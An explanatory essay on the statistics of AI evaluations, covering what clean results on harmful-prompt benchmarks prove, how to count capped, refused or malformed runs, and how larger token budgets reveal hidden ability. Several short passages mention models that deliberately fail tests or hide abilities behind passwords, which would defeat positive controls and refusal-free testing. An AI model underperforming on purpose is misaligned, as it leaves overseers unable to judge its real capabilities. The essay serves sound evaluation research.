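AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model complies with such requests at a rate of either 1% or 0.5%, and the two are equally likely. If it refuses all 520 prompts, the likelihood ratio is 0.07, and the probability that it has the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%.

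The evidential ceiling is Kaur's term for the largest shift in belief that one result can produce within a fixed testing budget. For evidence of safety from a set of prompts, the ceiling is reached when testers use the whole budget and every attempt fails. Regrading or summarising the same results cannot raise it. If a decision requires a likelihood ratio of τ or lower, a clean result can provide it only when the elevated rate is above

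p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)],

where N is the largest feasible number of trials and r is p_s divided by p_u. With 100,000 trials and r = 0.5, even halving the odds requires an elevated rate of at least 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that below this rate no feasible benchmark can certify safety to that standard. The 100,000 is an assumption about cost, however, and a laboratory able to run ten million independent trials could go a hundred times lower.

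The required τ depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator might consider releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, that regulator needs τ = 0.01, which takes 915 clean trials if the elevated rate is 1%, but about 92,000 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items.

Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a result with one harmful response. For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this happens when the elevated rate is above about 0.13%. At 0.2%, a clean result multiplies the odds of an elevated rate by 0.59, while one harmful response multiplies them by only 1.19. At one in 100,000, a clean result leaves the odds almost unchanged, while one harmful response nearly doubles them.

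When the harm rates being compared are higher, even a single harmful response can be evidence for the lower one. A model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful responses in 520 trials, and one with a 0.5% rate should produce two or three. Seeing only one is therefore evidence for the 0.5% rate, and seeing none is stronger evidence for it.

### Are null results worth anything?

Kaur wrote partly in answer to the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. There are good arguments for that view. A clean result on one set of prompts does not establish a limit on the harm rate for another set unless something links the two. Kaur found that prompts in two common benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. But those were ordinary messages, and nobody has a large public collection of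 real attacks to compare with the benchmarks.

Null results are most informative when the harm would be fairly common. If a model has a 1% chance of responding harmfully to each prompt, it has less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful responses to 299 independent prompts, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. If the rate is 0.1%, getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the suites contains.

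Both views can be right because they concern different claims. Null results can give a useful estimate of how often a model produces harm in response to prompts like those tested, but they are much weaker evidence that it can't produce the harm under any elicitation. Kaur agrees that, for this second claim, a clean result on a benchmark for a rare harm has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however large the benchmark is. One reproduced harmful response is far more informative. If the procedure gives a false positive once in 1,000 cases, such a response multiplies the odds that the model is capable by about 1,000.

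### Better probes or more of them

A failed search is better evidence that an ability is absent if the search would probably have found the ability had it been present. To account for this, Kaur replaces the two harm rates with q₁, the chance that a procedure brings out the harm if the model is dangerous, and q₀, the chance that it does so if the model is acceptable. One failed trial multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

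How much a failed attack lowers the odds that a model is dangerous depends on how often the attack succeeds against acceptable models as well as dangerous ones. Suppose a campaign by skilled testers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then divides the odds of danger by nine. If a fixed benchmark elicits bad behavior on 0.1% of prompts from dangerous models and 0.05% from acceptable ones, it takes about 4,400 prompts without bad behavior to reduce the odds by the same factor. But if the campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, even five failed campaigns divide the odds by less than eight.

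These calculations assume that the trials are independent. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, basing each on the last reply, has carried out only one trial. To repeat it, testers must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first trial. The statistics for repeated success in *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, also assume independent attempts at a task under a fixed configuration.

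Prompts in a fixed benchmark often share a template, so a model that refuses one is likely to refuse others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If 600 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 176 independent prompts. As a rough guide, this raises the upper bound on the model's success rate after 600 failures from 0.5% to 1.7%.

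Published reports rarely contain enough detail for this correction. Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model counted four flagged prompts out of 328, but the testers had sampled five responses to each, so readers can't work out what share of the responses was harmful. In nine such reports from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials. None came with the information needed to judge whether the trials were independent.

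The elicitation rates are harder to justify than the sample size. Kaur's 90% and 10% are illustrations, and real values have to come from experiments. Estimating q₁ requires positive controls, which are reference models known to have the ability. A few controls are not enough. Even if a campaign succeeds on all five controls, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is only 55%. At that bound, with q₀ at 10%, a failed campaign divides the odds that the system has the ability by two instead of nine. The controls must also resemble the system under test, and a system that deliberately fails may not behave like any of them.

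q₀ is hard to estimate when an acceptable model can still produce some harm. It is easier to estimate when the alternative is that the model lacks the ability altogether, because then only a false success could make the campaign appear to work.

### Can adaptive search beat the 1/p cost?

If a harm occurs with probability p on each attempt, direct sampling needs about 1/p attempts, on average, to see it once, and about 3/p attempts without seeing it to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. Some methods for estimating rare events already need fewer attempts. Kaur's limit would change if an adaptive method could find rare harms in a number of attempts that grows more slowly than 1/p.

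Importance sampling can estimate the rate of a rare event with fewer samples than direct sampling. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) describes the general method. Testers sample from a modified distribution in which the event is more common, then weight each result by how likely it was under the original distribution. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, then sampled from that. They estimated harm rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 direct samples would usually show no harm, and the tester could conclude only that the rate was below 0.6%. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

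Multilevel splitting can, in principle, reduce the number of attempts needed far more. Suppose an outcome has a probability p of one in a billion, but an attempt reaches it through nine stages, each with a one in ten chance of success. Testers can start 1,000 attempts, copy the ones that pass the first stage, continue from those copies, and do the same at each later stage. They need about 9,000 partial attempts, while direct sampling would take billions of attempts. The number of partial attempts grows with the number of stages, and so roughly with the logarithm of 1/p.

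*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied a version of splitting to small language models with one to four layers to estimate the chance that a model would output a particular token, for chances between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The method works on the model's internal activity, and its estimates can be biased if the assumed distribution of that activity is wrong. Parulekar and Liu note that methods that search through input text often find no examples of the rarest events and estimate their probability as zero. The rule of three does not apply to such a zero, because the search may have missed the inputs that cause the event.

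The saving also depends on having a signal that shows which partial attempts are promising. Liu and colleagues paused a model's writing at intervals, made more copies of promising beginnings and kept fewer of the others. They adjusted the samples' weights to keep the final estimate unbiased. In one test, the event was a toxic continuation of a children's story, which had a chance of about 1.2 in 100,000. With the best signal from the model's internal activity, the method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. It was only 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling with a toxicity score alone, and 0.18 times with random grouping.

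For some hidden abilities, testers can see partial progress. An agent that breaks into a network passes through recognisable stages, and testers can restart it from the furthest one it has reached. The password-locked models that Le and colleagues studied are harder to test if a wrong password gives no sign of being close to the right one. Someone who can only send prompts would then have to guess, and there are about 141 trillion possible passwords of ten lower-case letters.

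## How should a run that was cut short or refused be counted?

Suppose testers run a system 100 times on tasks of one kind. It succeeds 30 times and gives a wrong final answer 20 times. Another 35 runs hit the step cap unfinished, and in the remaining 15 the system refuses the request. The testers could report any of three results:

- 30%, if they count the 50 runs without an answer as failures
- 60%, if they drop those runs and divide the 30 successes by the 50 runs that finished
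- between 30% and 80%, if they set all 50 unknown outcomes first to failure and then to success

The system, as set up, completes the task within this cap 30% of the time. For this measure, runs that reach the cap without succeeding and runs that end in refusal both count as failures. Their outcomes are missing only when the testers ask about capability in a wider sense, such as how often the system would succeed with more steps and without refusing. For that question, 30% is a lower bound. Using it as an estimate would assume that none of the 50 runs could have succeeded.

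The 60% figure rests on an assumption too. Let q be the unknown success rate that the 50 runs would have had. Then

success rate = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × q.

Setting q to 0 gives 30%, and setting it to 1 gives 80%. Dropping the runs amounts to setting q to 0.6, the rate among runs that finished. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that it is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is also doubtful here, because harder tasks are more likely to hit a cap and more dangerous requests are more likely to be refused.

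The range from 30% to 80% is one of the worst-case bounds that the economist Manski has developed since 1989. Its width equals the share of outcomes that are missing, so 10,000 runs in the same proportions would give the same range. With only 100 runs, the testers must also allow for chance, which moves the 95% bounds to about 22% and 86%.

Many researchers dislike such wide ranges. In 1954, the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similar calculation for survey non-response, but Cochran later dismissed the resulting ranges as too wide to be useful. Manski replies with a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. He recommends starting with the widest range and adding assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see how much each one narrows it. In the example, testers might assume that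 the capped runs would have succeeded no more often than the finished ones. At most 21 of the 35 would then have succeeded, which lowers the upper bound from 80% to 66%. The same assumption is harder to defend for refusals, because a system may refuse exactly the requests it could fulfil.

Comparing sources can also narrow the range. Manski gives an example of three clinicians whose records, each with missing outcomes, put a survival rate at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If their patients have the same true rate, it must lie in all three ranges, and so between 50% and 60%. Testers could do the same with a model served by several providers, if they were confident that its abilities didn't depend on the provider.

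### Using the time at which each run stopped

Worst-case bounds don't account for how far a run got before it stopped. Survival analysis, the statistics of time until an event, uses that information. Here the event is success, so a run "survives" until it succeeds.

In an example with ten runs, three succeed, at steps 5, 8 and 12. Technical faults cut off two others, at steps 6 and 10, and the remaining five reach a cap at step 20. At each step where a run succeeds, the Kaplan–Meier method multiplies its current estimate of the share of runs without a success by the fraction of runs still under way just before that step that did not succeed at it.

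| Step | Runs still going | Event | Estimated share without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 success | 9/10 = 0.900 |
| 6 | 9 | 1 cut-off | 0.900 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 success | 0.900 × 7/8 = 0.788 |
| 10 | 7 | 1 cut-off | 0.788 |
| 12 | 6 | 1 success | 0.788 × 5/6 = 0.656 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 cut-offs | 0.656 |

The estimated chance of success by step 12 is 1 − 0.656, or about 34%. The naive figure, three successes in ten runs, is 30%. The share of runs without success by step t is the product of (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ) over every step up to t with a success, where dⱼ is the number of successes at that step and nⱼ is the number of runs still going.

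The extra four points come from the two runs that ended early. Each run starts with a weight of one tenth. When the first of these runs stops at step 6, the method splits its weight equally among the eight runs that remain. When the second stops at step 10, the method splits its weight among the remaining six. Later successes therefore count for more, and the three successes add up to 0.1 + 0.1125 + 0.13125 = 0.344. This is reasonable if the two lost runs would have gone on like the others. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* states the same assumption for patients, that those who leave a study have the same chance of the event as those who stay.

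Without that assumption, the success rate in these ten runs by step 12 is between 30% and 50%, because one or both of the two lost runs might have succeeded by then. With only ten runs, the standard error of the 34% estimate is also large, at about 16 percentage points.

The five runs that reached step 20 provide no data on later steps, so the estimate stops at step 20. For success by step 40, the worst-case range for these ten runs is 30% to 100%.

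If every run has the same cap and none stops early for another reason, the Kaplan–Meier estimate equals the simple proportion. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applied the method to such data, measuring how many steps agents wait before making a claim that ends the episode, with a limit of 20. It also reported the area under the curve up to the limit, which is the average number of steps an agent waits when any longer wait is counted as 20. In the ten-run example, the corresponding average is about 16 steps before success.

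### Why a wrong answer is not a cut-off

A run that ends in a wrong final answer is not censored, because its outcome is known. Survival analysts call such an ending a competing outcome because it prevents the event of interest, here success, from happening.

If the runs at steps 6 and 10 had ended in wrong answers instead of technical faults, exactly three of the ten runs would have succeeded by step 12, a success rate of 30%. A Kaplan–Meier calculation that treats the wrong answers as censored would still give 34%, because it shifts the weight of the two failed runs to runs that later succeeded.

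The error grows with the number of wrong answers. If 60 of 100 runs give a wrong answer at step 10, 20 succeed at step 15 and 20 reach the cap, the misapplied method divides the 20 successes by the 40 runs still going at step 15 and gives 50%. The correct calculation, called the cumulative incidence, multiplies the chance of success at each step by the share of all runs still going at that step. Here that is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

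Kim (2024), in *Competing risks data in clinical oncology*, shows the same mistake with 81 transplant patients, who could relapse or die from the treatment. Censoring each outcome when estimating the other put the three-year risks at 50% for relapse and 58% for death from treatment. These total 108%, although the outcomes are mutually exclusive and some patients were alive and free of disease. The correct estimates were 30% and 50%.

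The rules of the test determine whether a wrong answer ends the run. If the system learns that its answer was wrong and may try again, the run continues, and an analyst should follow it until it succeeds or stops.

### Slow runs and runs that would never succeed

The five runs still going at step 20 might have needed 25 steps, or they might never have succeeded. A model that allows for both writes the share without success at step t as

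S(t) = π + (1 − π) × Sᵤ(t),

where π is the share of runs that would never succeed and Sᵤ(t) describes the others. Medical statisticians call this a cure model, with π as the share of patients who are cured and will never relapse. The observed curve fits π = 0.656, with every remaining run hopeless, and it fits π = 0 equally well, with every remaining run merely slow.

Analysts usually look for a plateau, a stretch at the end of the curve with no further events. *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* explains that the plateau's height can estimate the cured share if follow-up was long enough. Formal tests exist for that condition, but Putter and Andersen (2026) show in *No cure for cure models* how these tests can mislead. In their simulation of 5,000 subjects, each subject's follow-up ended at a random time between 2 and 3. The curves levelled off at around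 55%, the tests confirmed both a plateau and sufficient follow-up, and a cure model estimated that 56% of one group and 54% of the other would never have the event.

In fact, all of them would eventually have had it. Putter and Andersen had made the risk rise and fall in waves, and the follow-up had ended during a lull. When they extended the follow-up to between times 6 and 7, the plateau fell to about 25%, and that plateau also passed the tests.

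The same caution applies when an AI system's success curve flattens at the end. In *DeskCraft* (2026), a test of office work on a desktop computer, the model Kimi K2.6 solved 13 tasks between steps 100 and 200, and none between step 200 and the cap at step 300. Success had clearly become rare by then, but this doesn't show that the unsolved tasks were beyond the model.

### Why the log cannot test the main assumption

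The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that the time at which a run is stopped is independent of when it would have succeeded. When the two are related, the censoring is informative. Suppose a tester watches 100 runs and stops 50 of them at step 10. Of the other 50, 20 succeed by step 20 and 30 reach the cap there. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of success by step 20 is 40%.

Suppose a tester starts 100 runs, stops 50 of them early, and records 20 successes among the 50 that finish. If the tester chose which runs to stop at random, 40% is a fair estimate of the success rate. If the tester stopped 50 runs after correctly judging that they would fail, the true rate is 20%. If all 50 were about to succeed, it is 70%. The log would be identical in all three cases, so a reader can't tell from it which rate is right.

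Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that this problem is general. He considered laboratory animals exposed to several causes of death. Each animal has a potential survival time for every cause, which is the age at which it would die if that were the only cause. The experimenter sees only the shortest of these times and the corresponding cause. Tsiatis showed that a model with independent potential times can exactly reproduce any pattern of observed deaths, however strongly the true times depend on one another. Even with unlimited data, a good fit by such a model is therefore not evidence that the times are independent.

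He also showed how large the error can be. In one of his examples, the chance that an animal's potential times exceed t₁ for the first cause and t₂ for the second is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂).

The last term links the two causes, so that animals that would survive the first longer tend to die sooner from the second. Acting alone, the first cause would kill 63% of the animals by time 10. Assuming the causes are independent gives 86%, even if the arithmetic is correct. For AI runs, success corresponds to the first cause and a tester's decision to stop corresponds to the second. If testers tend to stop slow runs early, the Kaplan–Meier method overstates the success rate in the same way.

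Data on the subjects' characteristics can sometimes get around the theorem, which Heckman and Honoré credit to David Cox as well as to Tsiatis. In *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989), they found conditions under which the theorem no longer applies when such data are available. Those conditions include a particular form for how the characteristics affect the timing, so an analyst who relies on them replaces one assumption with another.

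### Choosing at random which runs to stop

Unlike doctors, AI testers can often save a run's state and resume it later. The tester who stopped 50 runs could pick 10 of them at random and let them continue to step 20. If one succeeds, it counts as five successes, because each of the ten represents five stopped runs. The estimated success rate for all 100 runs is then (20 + 5)/100, or 25%. This estimate is rough, because one success in ten is compatible with a rate of up to 39% among the stopped runs, which would bring the total close to 40%. But it no longer depends on the tester's judgement about which runs were hopeless.

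This technique is called inverse-probability weighting. Each observed outcome counts as one divided by the chance that the tester would observe it, which is 10/50 here. The Kaplan–Meier method does the same with estimated chances. In the ten-run example, a run had an estimated chance of 8/9 × 6/7, or 0.76, of not being cut off before step 12. The success at that step therefore counted as 1/0.76, or about 1.31 runs.

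The weights work under two conditions. First, among runs with the same known features, the chance of observing a run must not depend on its unseen outcome. Second, every kind of run must have some chance of continuing, because no weight can make up for a kind that testers always stop.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) introduces a method called PROBE that meets both conditions by design. Tasks arrive one after another, and before each one PROBE predicts an upper limit on the number of interactions the agent will need to succeed. The limits are meant to hold for, say, 90% of tasks, while average resource use per task stays within a budget. In the version tested, PROBE runs the agent on each task up to the predicted limit with probability π, and otherwise does not run it. Because PROBE sets π itself, the weight 1/π is known exactly. For example, if π is one quarter,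 a run in which the agent has not succeeded by the limit counts as four misses.

Large weights make the estimates noisy, so PROBE adds a correction. When it skips a task, it uses a model's guess of the chance of a miss, and when it runs a task, it subtracts enough of the guess to cancel the guesses' effect on average. A bad guess makes the result noisier but doesn't bias it. After each task, the method raises its future limits if the miss rate is above 10% and lowers them if it is below.

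Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on software repair, medical document search and instruction following. The raw predictions were too low in the first two settings. Weighting alone set limits higher than necessary, so they held more often than the 90% target. PROBE's limits were lower and held closer to 90% of the time.

Its mathematical guarantee is looser than these results. Part of the guarantee is an allowance for the luck of the draws, which per task is roughly

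√(2 ln(1/δ) / (g × T)),

where T is the number of tasks, g the smallest permitted value of π and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With g = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the allowance is about 25 percentage points after 1,000 tasks and 2.5 points after 100,000. The guarantee also covers the average over all tasks and not each one, and it takes the success checker to be reliable. And if the agent could never solve more than 10% of the tasks, no finite limit would hold for 90% of them.

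### How common endings differ

The right treatment of an unfinished run depends on why it ended and on the question.

| How the run ended | Success in the tested set-up | Capability in a wider set-up |
|---|---|---|
| It reached a fixed cap | Failure | Censored at the cap |
| A tester stopped it as hopeless | Unknown | Unknown, with informative censoring |
| It produced malformed output | Failure, unless the test software caused the fault | Unknown until testers repair the interface |
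| The system gave up | Failure | Unknown until testers have it continue |
| The system refused | Failure | Missing for a reason |

A fixed cap is the easiest case to handle, because testers set it before they know how a run will go. But the analyst must measure time in the same unit as the cap. A token cap stops a wordy run at an earlier step than a terse one, so if a system writes more when it is stuck, plotting the curve in steps introduces informative censoring. Plotting it in tokens avoids this.

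Even a fixed cap on response length can distort a comparison when it affects one side more than the other. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 combinations of model and settings the same office tasks with a menu of either 8 or 128 software tools. The larger menu lowered the success rate by 12.3 percentage points. But a run ended if any response reached 1,024 tokens. Out of 3,024 runs with each menu, this happened in 48 with the small menu and 411 with the large one, in most cases before the model had used any tool.

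Xu, Dong and colleagues calculated worst-case bounds on the effect of the menu. If all 411 truncated runs with the large menu would have succeeded and none of the 48 with the smaller menu, the 12.3-point loss becomes a gain of 1.3 points. In the opposite case, the loss grows to 13.9 points. The data alone therefore don't establish whether the larger menu does any harm. If we also assume that truncated runs would have turned out alike under both menus, the loss is between 0.3 points (if all succeed) and 12.3 points (if all fail), so the larger menu does some harm. The researchers then raised the cap sixteenfold for the six combinations that had hit it most often, and the average loss for those combinations shrank from 43.7 points to 2.7.

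A tester who stops runs that look hopeless creates informative censoring, unless success has become impossible. *ToolBottleneckBench* stopped 477 runs because they had too few calls left to finish the task. Those runs are certain failures within that call limit, but their outcomes under a higher limit are unknown. Stopping a run because success merely looks unlikely is less safe, and a model's own forecast is a poor basis for that decision. *BAGEN* (2026) found that in failed runs of a box-pushing puzzle, models still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

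Systems also give up before using their whole budget. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* lists this and wrongly formatted answers among the reasons companies' tests underestimate their models. Giving up counts as a failure of the system as prompted, but with better elicitation the system might have continued and succeeded. Testers can investigate this by telling it to use its whole budget.

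### Malformed output

An agent acts by writing a tool call, a short piece of structured text that other software reads and carries out. If that software can't read the call, nothing happens, and the log may look as though the model never tried to act. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, tested the model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on a standard set of simple tool-use tasks. It scored 0.00 with the interface recommended in the documentation for its model family, and 0.96 on the same tasks with an interface made for that model.

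The missing successes were already in the saved text. When Wang and Sang applied a new text extractor to 100 of the original responses, it recovered 97 well-formed calls, 92 of which passed the benchmark's official check. Testers who keep the raw output can therefore rescore such runs without a statistical correction. This works only for tasks that a single call completes. In a longer task, if a call goes unread, the model doesn't get the result it needs for its next step, so testers have to repair the interface and rerun the task.

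The loss also grew with model size. The mismatched interface reported no calls from any of five versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, so a tester who relied on it would have seen no difference between them. But the number of responses per 100 that contained something shaped like a call rose from 0 for the smallest model to 4, 21, 36 and 80 for the larger ones.

Repairs do not always reveal hidden successes. On 115 simulated customer-service tasks, the matched interface raised the number of executed calls from 0 to 636, but solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10, which could be chance.

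Errors can also arise after the model has written a valid call. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 426 shell commands that had failed because a program could not parse them. In 306 cases, the model wrote valid text, but the software that passed it on cut it short or altered it. The agent then received an error message that wrongly identified its own text as the cause. The model made the mistake in 84 cases, so counting all 426 as its errors would have overstated its share about fivefold. Dropping them all would also bias the results, because long commands and those with unusual characters are more likely to be damaged this way.

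### Refusals

Whether a model refuses a task depends on what the task asks for, so refused tasks are unlikely to resemble the others. *JudgeSense* (2026), which studies language models as graders, found that one model declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none when given identical prompts. If the software logs a refusal as an unreadable answer, the testers will look for a formatting problem that doesn't exist.

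Dropping refusals can also make a prompt look better than it is. Suppose prompt A produces 30 successes and 70 failures in 100 attempts, and prompt B produces 30 successes, 20 failures and 50 refusals. Without the refusals, B scores 60% and A scores 30%, although both succeeded equally often. B may have led the model to refuse tasks it would otherwise have failed. *JudgeSense* therefore reports worst-case bounds beside the result for answered items.

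Other researchers fill in the missing answers. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, leaves refusals and unreadable answers out of its main analysis, then repeats the analysis with each one replaced by the most common answer to the same question. This shows whether the conclusion holds under that one guess, but the model may have refused where its answer would have been unusual. Sometimes the refusals are the behaviour of interest. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that bias tests that remove refusals before scoring can't detect a model that refuses some groups of people more often than others.

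For dangerous abilities, testers can go further and test a version of the model without refusal training. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes testing several snapshots from different points in training. Some were "helpful-only", meaning that the company had removed the safeguards and the training to avoid harm. Anthropic also had another model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities, including some from a helpful-only snapshot, for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness (system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*).

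In the example of 100 runs, suppose that a helpful-only version attempts the 15 refused tasks, succeeds at nine and fails at six. If the permitted elicitation includes this kind of retraining, the successes count, and the lower bound rises from 30% to 39%. The upper bound falls from 80% to 74% only if the original model would also have failed those six tasks. It might not have, because the helpful-only version may come from an earlier stage of training or may have lost some skills in the retraining. Testers can check for this by giving both versions harmless tasks of similar difficulty. This method would miss a model that pretends to try and fails on purpose, because there is no refusal to count.

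### What partial progress can replace

Long tasks often have stages that testers can score separately. A run that completes six of nine stages before the cap shows that the system can complete those six, which sets a lower bound on its ability at a smaller task than the full one. Estimating its chance of completing all nine requires success rates for the last three stages, which nobody observed.

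Suppose that 40 of 100 runs complete stage six before the cap and none gets further. If the system would pass each of the three remaining stages 90% of the time without the cap, its overall success rate would be 0.4 × 0.9³, or 29%. At 50% per stage it would be 5%, and if the system cannot pass one of the stages it would be zero. Testers can narrow this range by starting new runs at stage seven from a prepared position. The results carry over to the full task if that position resembles one the system would have reached by itself.

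Extrapolating from shorter tasks is risky, as *ToolBottleneckBench* shows. Success rates were 91%, 88% and 85% on tasks that needed 2, 6 and 14 tool calls, but zero on tasks that needed 30. Of the 80 runs on the 30-call tasks, 69 exceeded their limit of 128,000 tokens, and none made more than 23 calls. The rates on the shorter tasks gave no sign of this drop, and we can infer little from the zero about whether the models could have finished with more tokens.

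Labels for the stage at which a run failed can also mislead. The benchmark's grader attributed 849 failures to choosing the wrong tools. The model had made no tool call in any of these runs, and 838 of them had hit the token cap on a response. The grader recorded the first requirement that a run had not met, and it checked tool choice before it checked for truncation.

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, treat partial progress as a probability. They score agents that state, at every step, how likely they are to eventually succeed. A common penalty for such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. On average, an agent does best under this rule by stating the chance it believes. Raghu and colleagues add up the scores across steps,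 giving more weight to early steps.

When a cap ends the run, the outcome is unknown. Their exact method replaces it with q, the chance that the run would have succeeded if it had continued from that point:

expected penalty = q × (penalty if it succeeds) + (1 − q) × (penalty if it fails).

If q is 0.6, an agent that forecast 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.49, or 0.25. An agent that forecast 0.1 has an expected penalty of 0.49. Because q is usually unknown, Raghu and colleagues also offer a pessimistic version that sets it to zero. The penalties then become 0.49 for the first agent and 0.01 for the second, so the worse forecaster gets the lower penalty. This version rewards agents for predicting whether they will succeed before the cut-off, rather than whether they would eventually have succeeded. In their experiments, it could lead to a different verdict than scoring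 only the runs that finished.

The exact method assumes that the stopping rule adds no information about the outcome beyond what the unfinished run already shows. A fixed step limit satisfies this assumption, but a monitor that stops runs because they seem likely to fail can violate it. Estimating q also takes many complete continuations from the point where a run stopped, which uses up some of the computation that testers saved by stopping.

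## How much more do AI systems achieve when they are given room to finish?

The most direct way to learn how an unfinished run would have ended is to rerun the system with a higher cap. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Budget Internalization*, testing Qwen3.5-4B, a small reasoning model, on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils.

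| Cap (tokens) | Responses that hit the cap | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100% | 0.0% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 0.3% |
| 8,000 | 95% | 9.2% |
| 16,000 | 67% | 34.2% |
| 32,000 | 33% | 65.4% |
| 64,000 | 7% | 78.8% |

The model solved almost four in five contest mathematics problems when it was allowed 64,000 tokens. A tester who stopped it at 4,000 tokens would have concluded that it could not do contest mathematics.

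The same figures show why testers shouldn't drop the unfinished responses. At 32,000 tokens, about two thirds of the responses finished and about two thirds were correct, so nearly every finished response was correct. Dropping the rest would have given a success rate close to 100%. Doubling the cap let another 27% of the responses finish, but only about half of those were correct, so the share of correct answers rose by only 13 points.

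A model sometimes has its answer long before it stops writing. When a response reached the token cap without an answer, Zavidnyi and colleagues inserted a marker that closed the reasoning, added a cue for the answer, and allowed a few more tokens. At the 4,000-token cap, this raised accuracy by 8.9 points on AIME contest problems and by 56.2 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. GPQA questions have four options, so lucky guesses could account for at most about 25 of those 56.2 points. The model therefore often needed a prompt to answer more than it needed extra room on the science questions, while on the contest problems it mostly needed more room.

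Low caps can also reverse a ranking, because reasoning models write at length before they answer. In Cochran (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, a model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model scored 34% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, when its reasoning was capped at 600 tokens. An ordinary model of similar size scored 85%. Few people would expect a reasoning model to be so much worse at arithmetic, but the two models differ in more than how much they write, so the cap may not explain the whole gap.

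### Agents with larger token budgets

Agents use far more tokens than models that answer a single question, because they read files, run programs and correct their own mistakes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, made the widest comparison in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, use many more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. Each model made ten runs per task, five of them with feedback on whether its submitted answers were correct. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the model replaced the early part with a summary.

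The table gives the average gain over the largest budget in common use. The last column gives the equivalent gain for a tenfold increase in budget, assuming that multiplying the budget by a given factor always adds the same gain.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
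| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench shows almost no gain in the fourth column only because its budget grew by little more than a third. All six models were still improving when they reached the 10-million-token limit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 of its problems, so 11.7 points amounts to between one and two problems.

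Some of these gains came from extra tries. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points without it. The first figure applies only to work where the system can check its answers, for example by running code.

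Testers can also split the same token budget across several shorter runs. McFadyen and colleagues calculated what would happen with ten such runs, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. On HealthBench, where one longer run had gained almost nothing, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did better with one long run. So even when longer runs don't raise the success rate, extra tokens may still help if they are split across several runs.

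### Cyber tasks

Hacking tests provide some of the strongest evidence that token limits hide ability. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests run with the security company Irregular on models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget passed 10 million. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones, which had tended to level off early.

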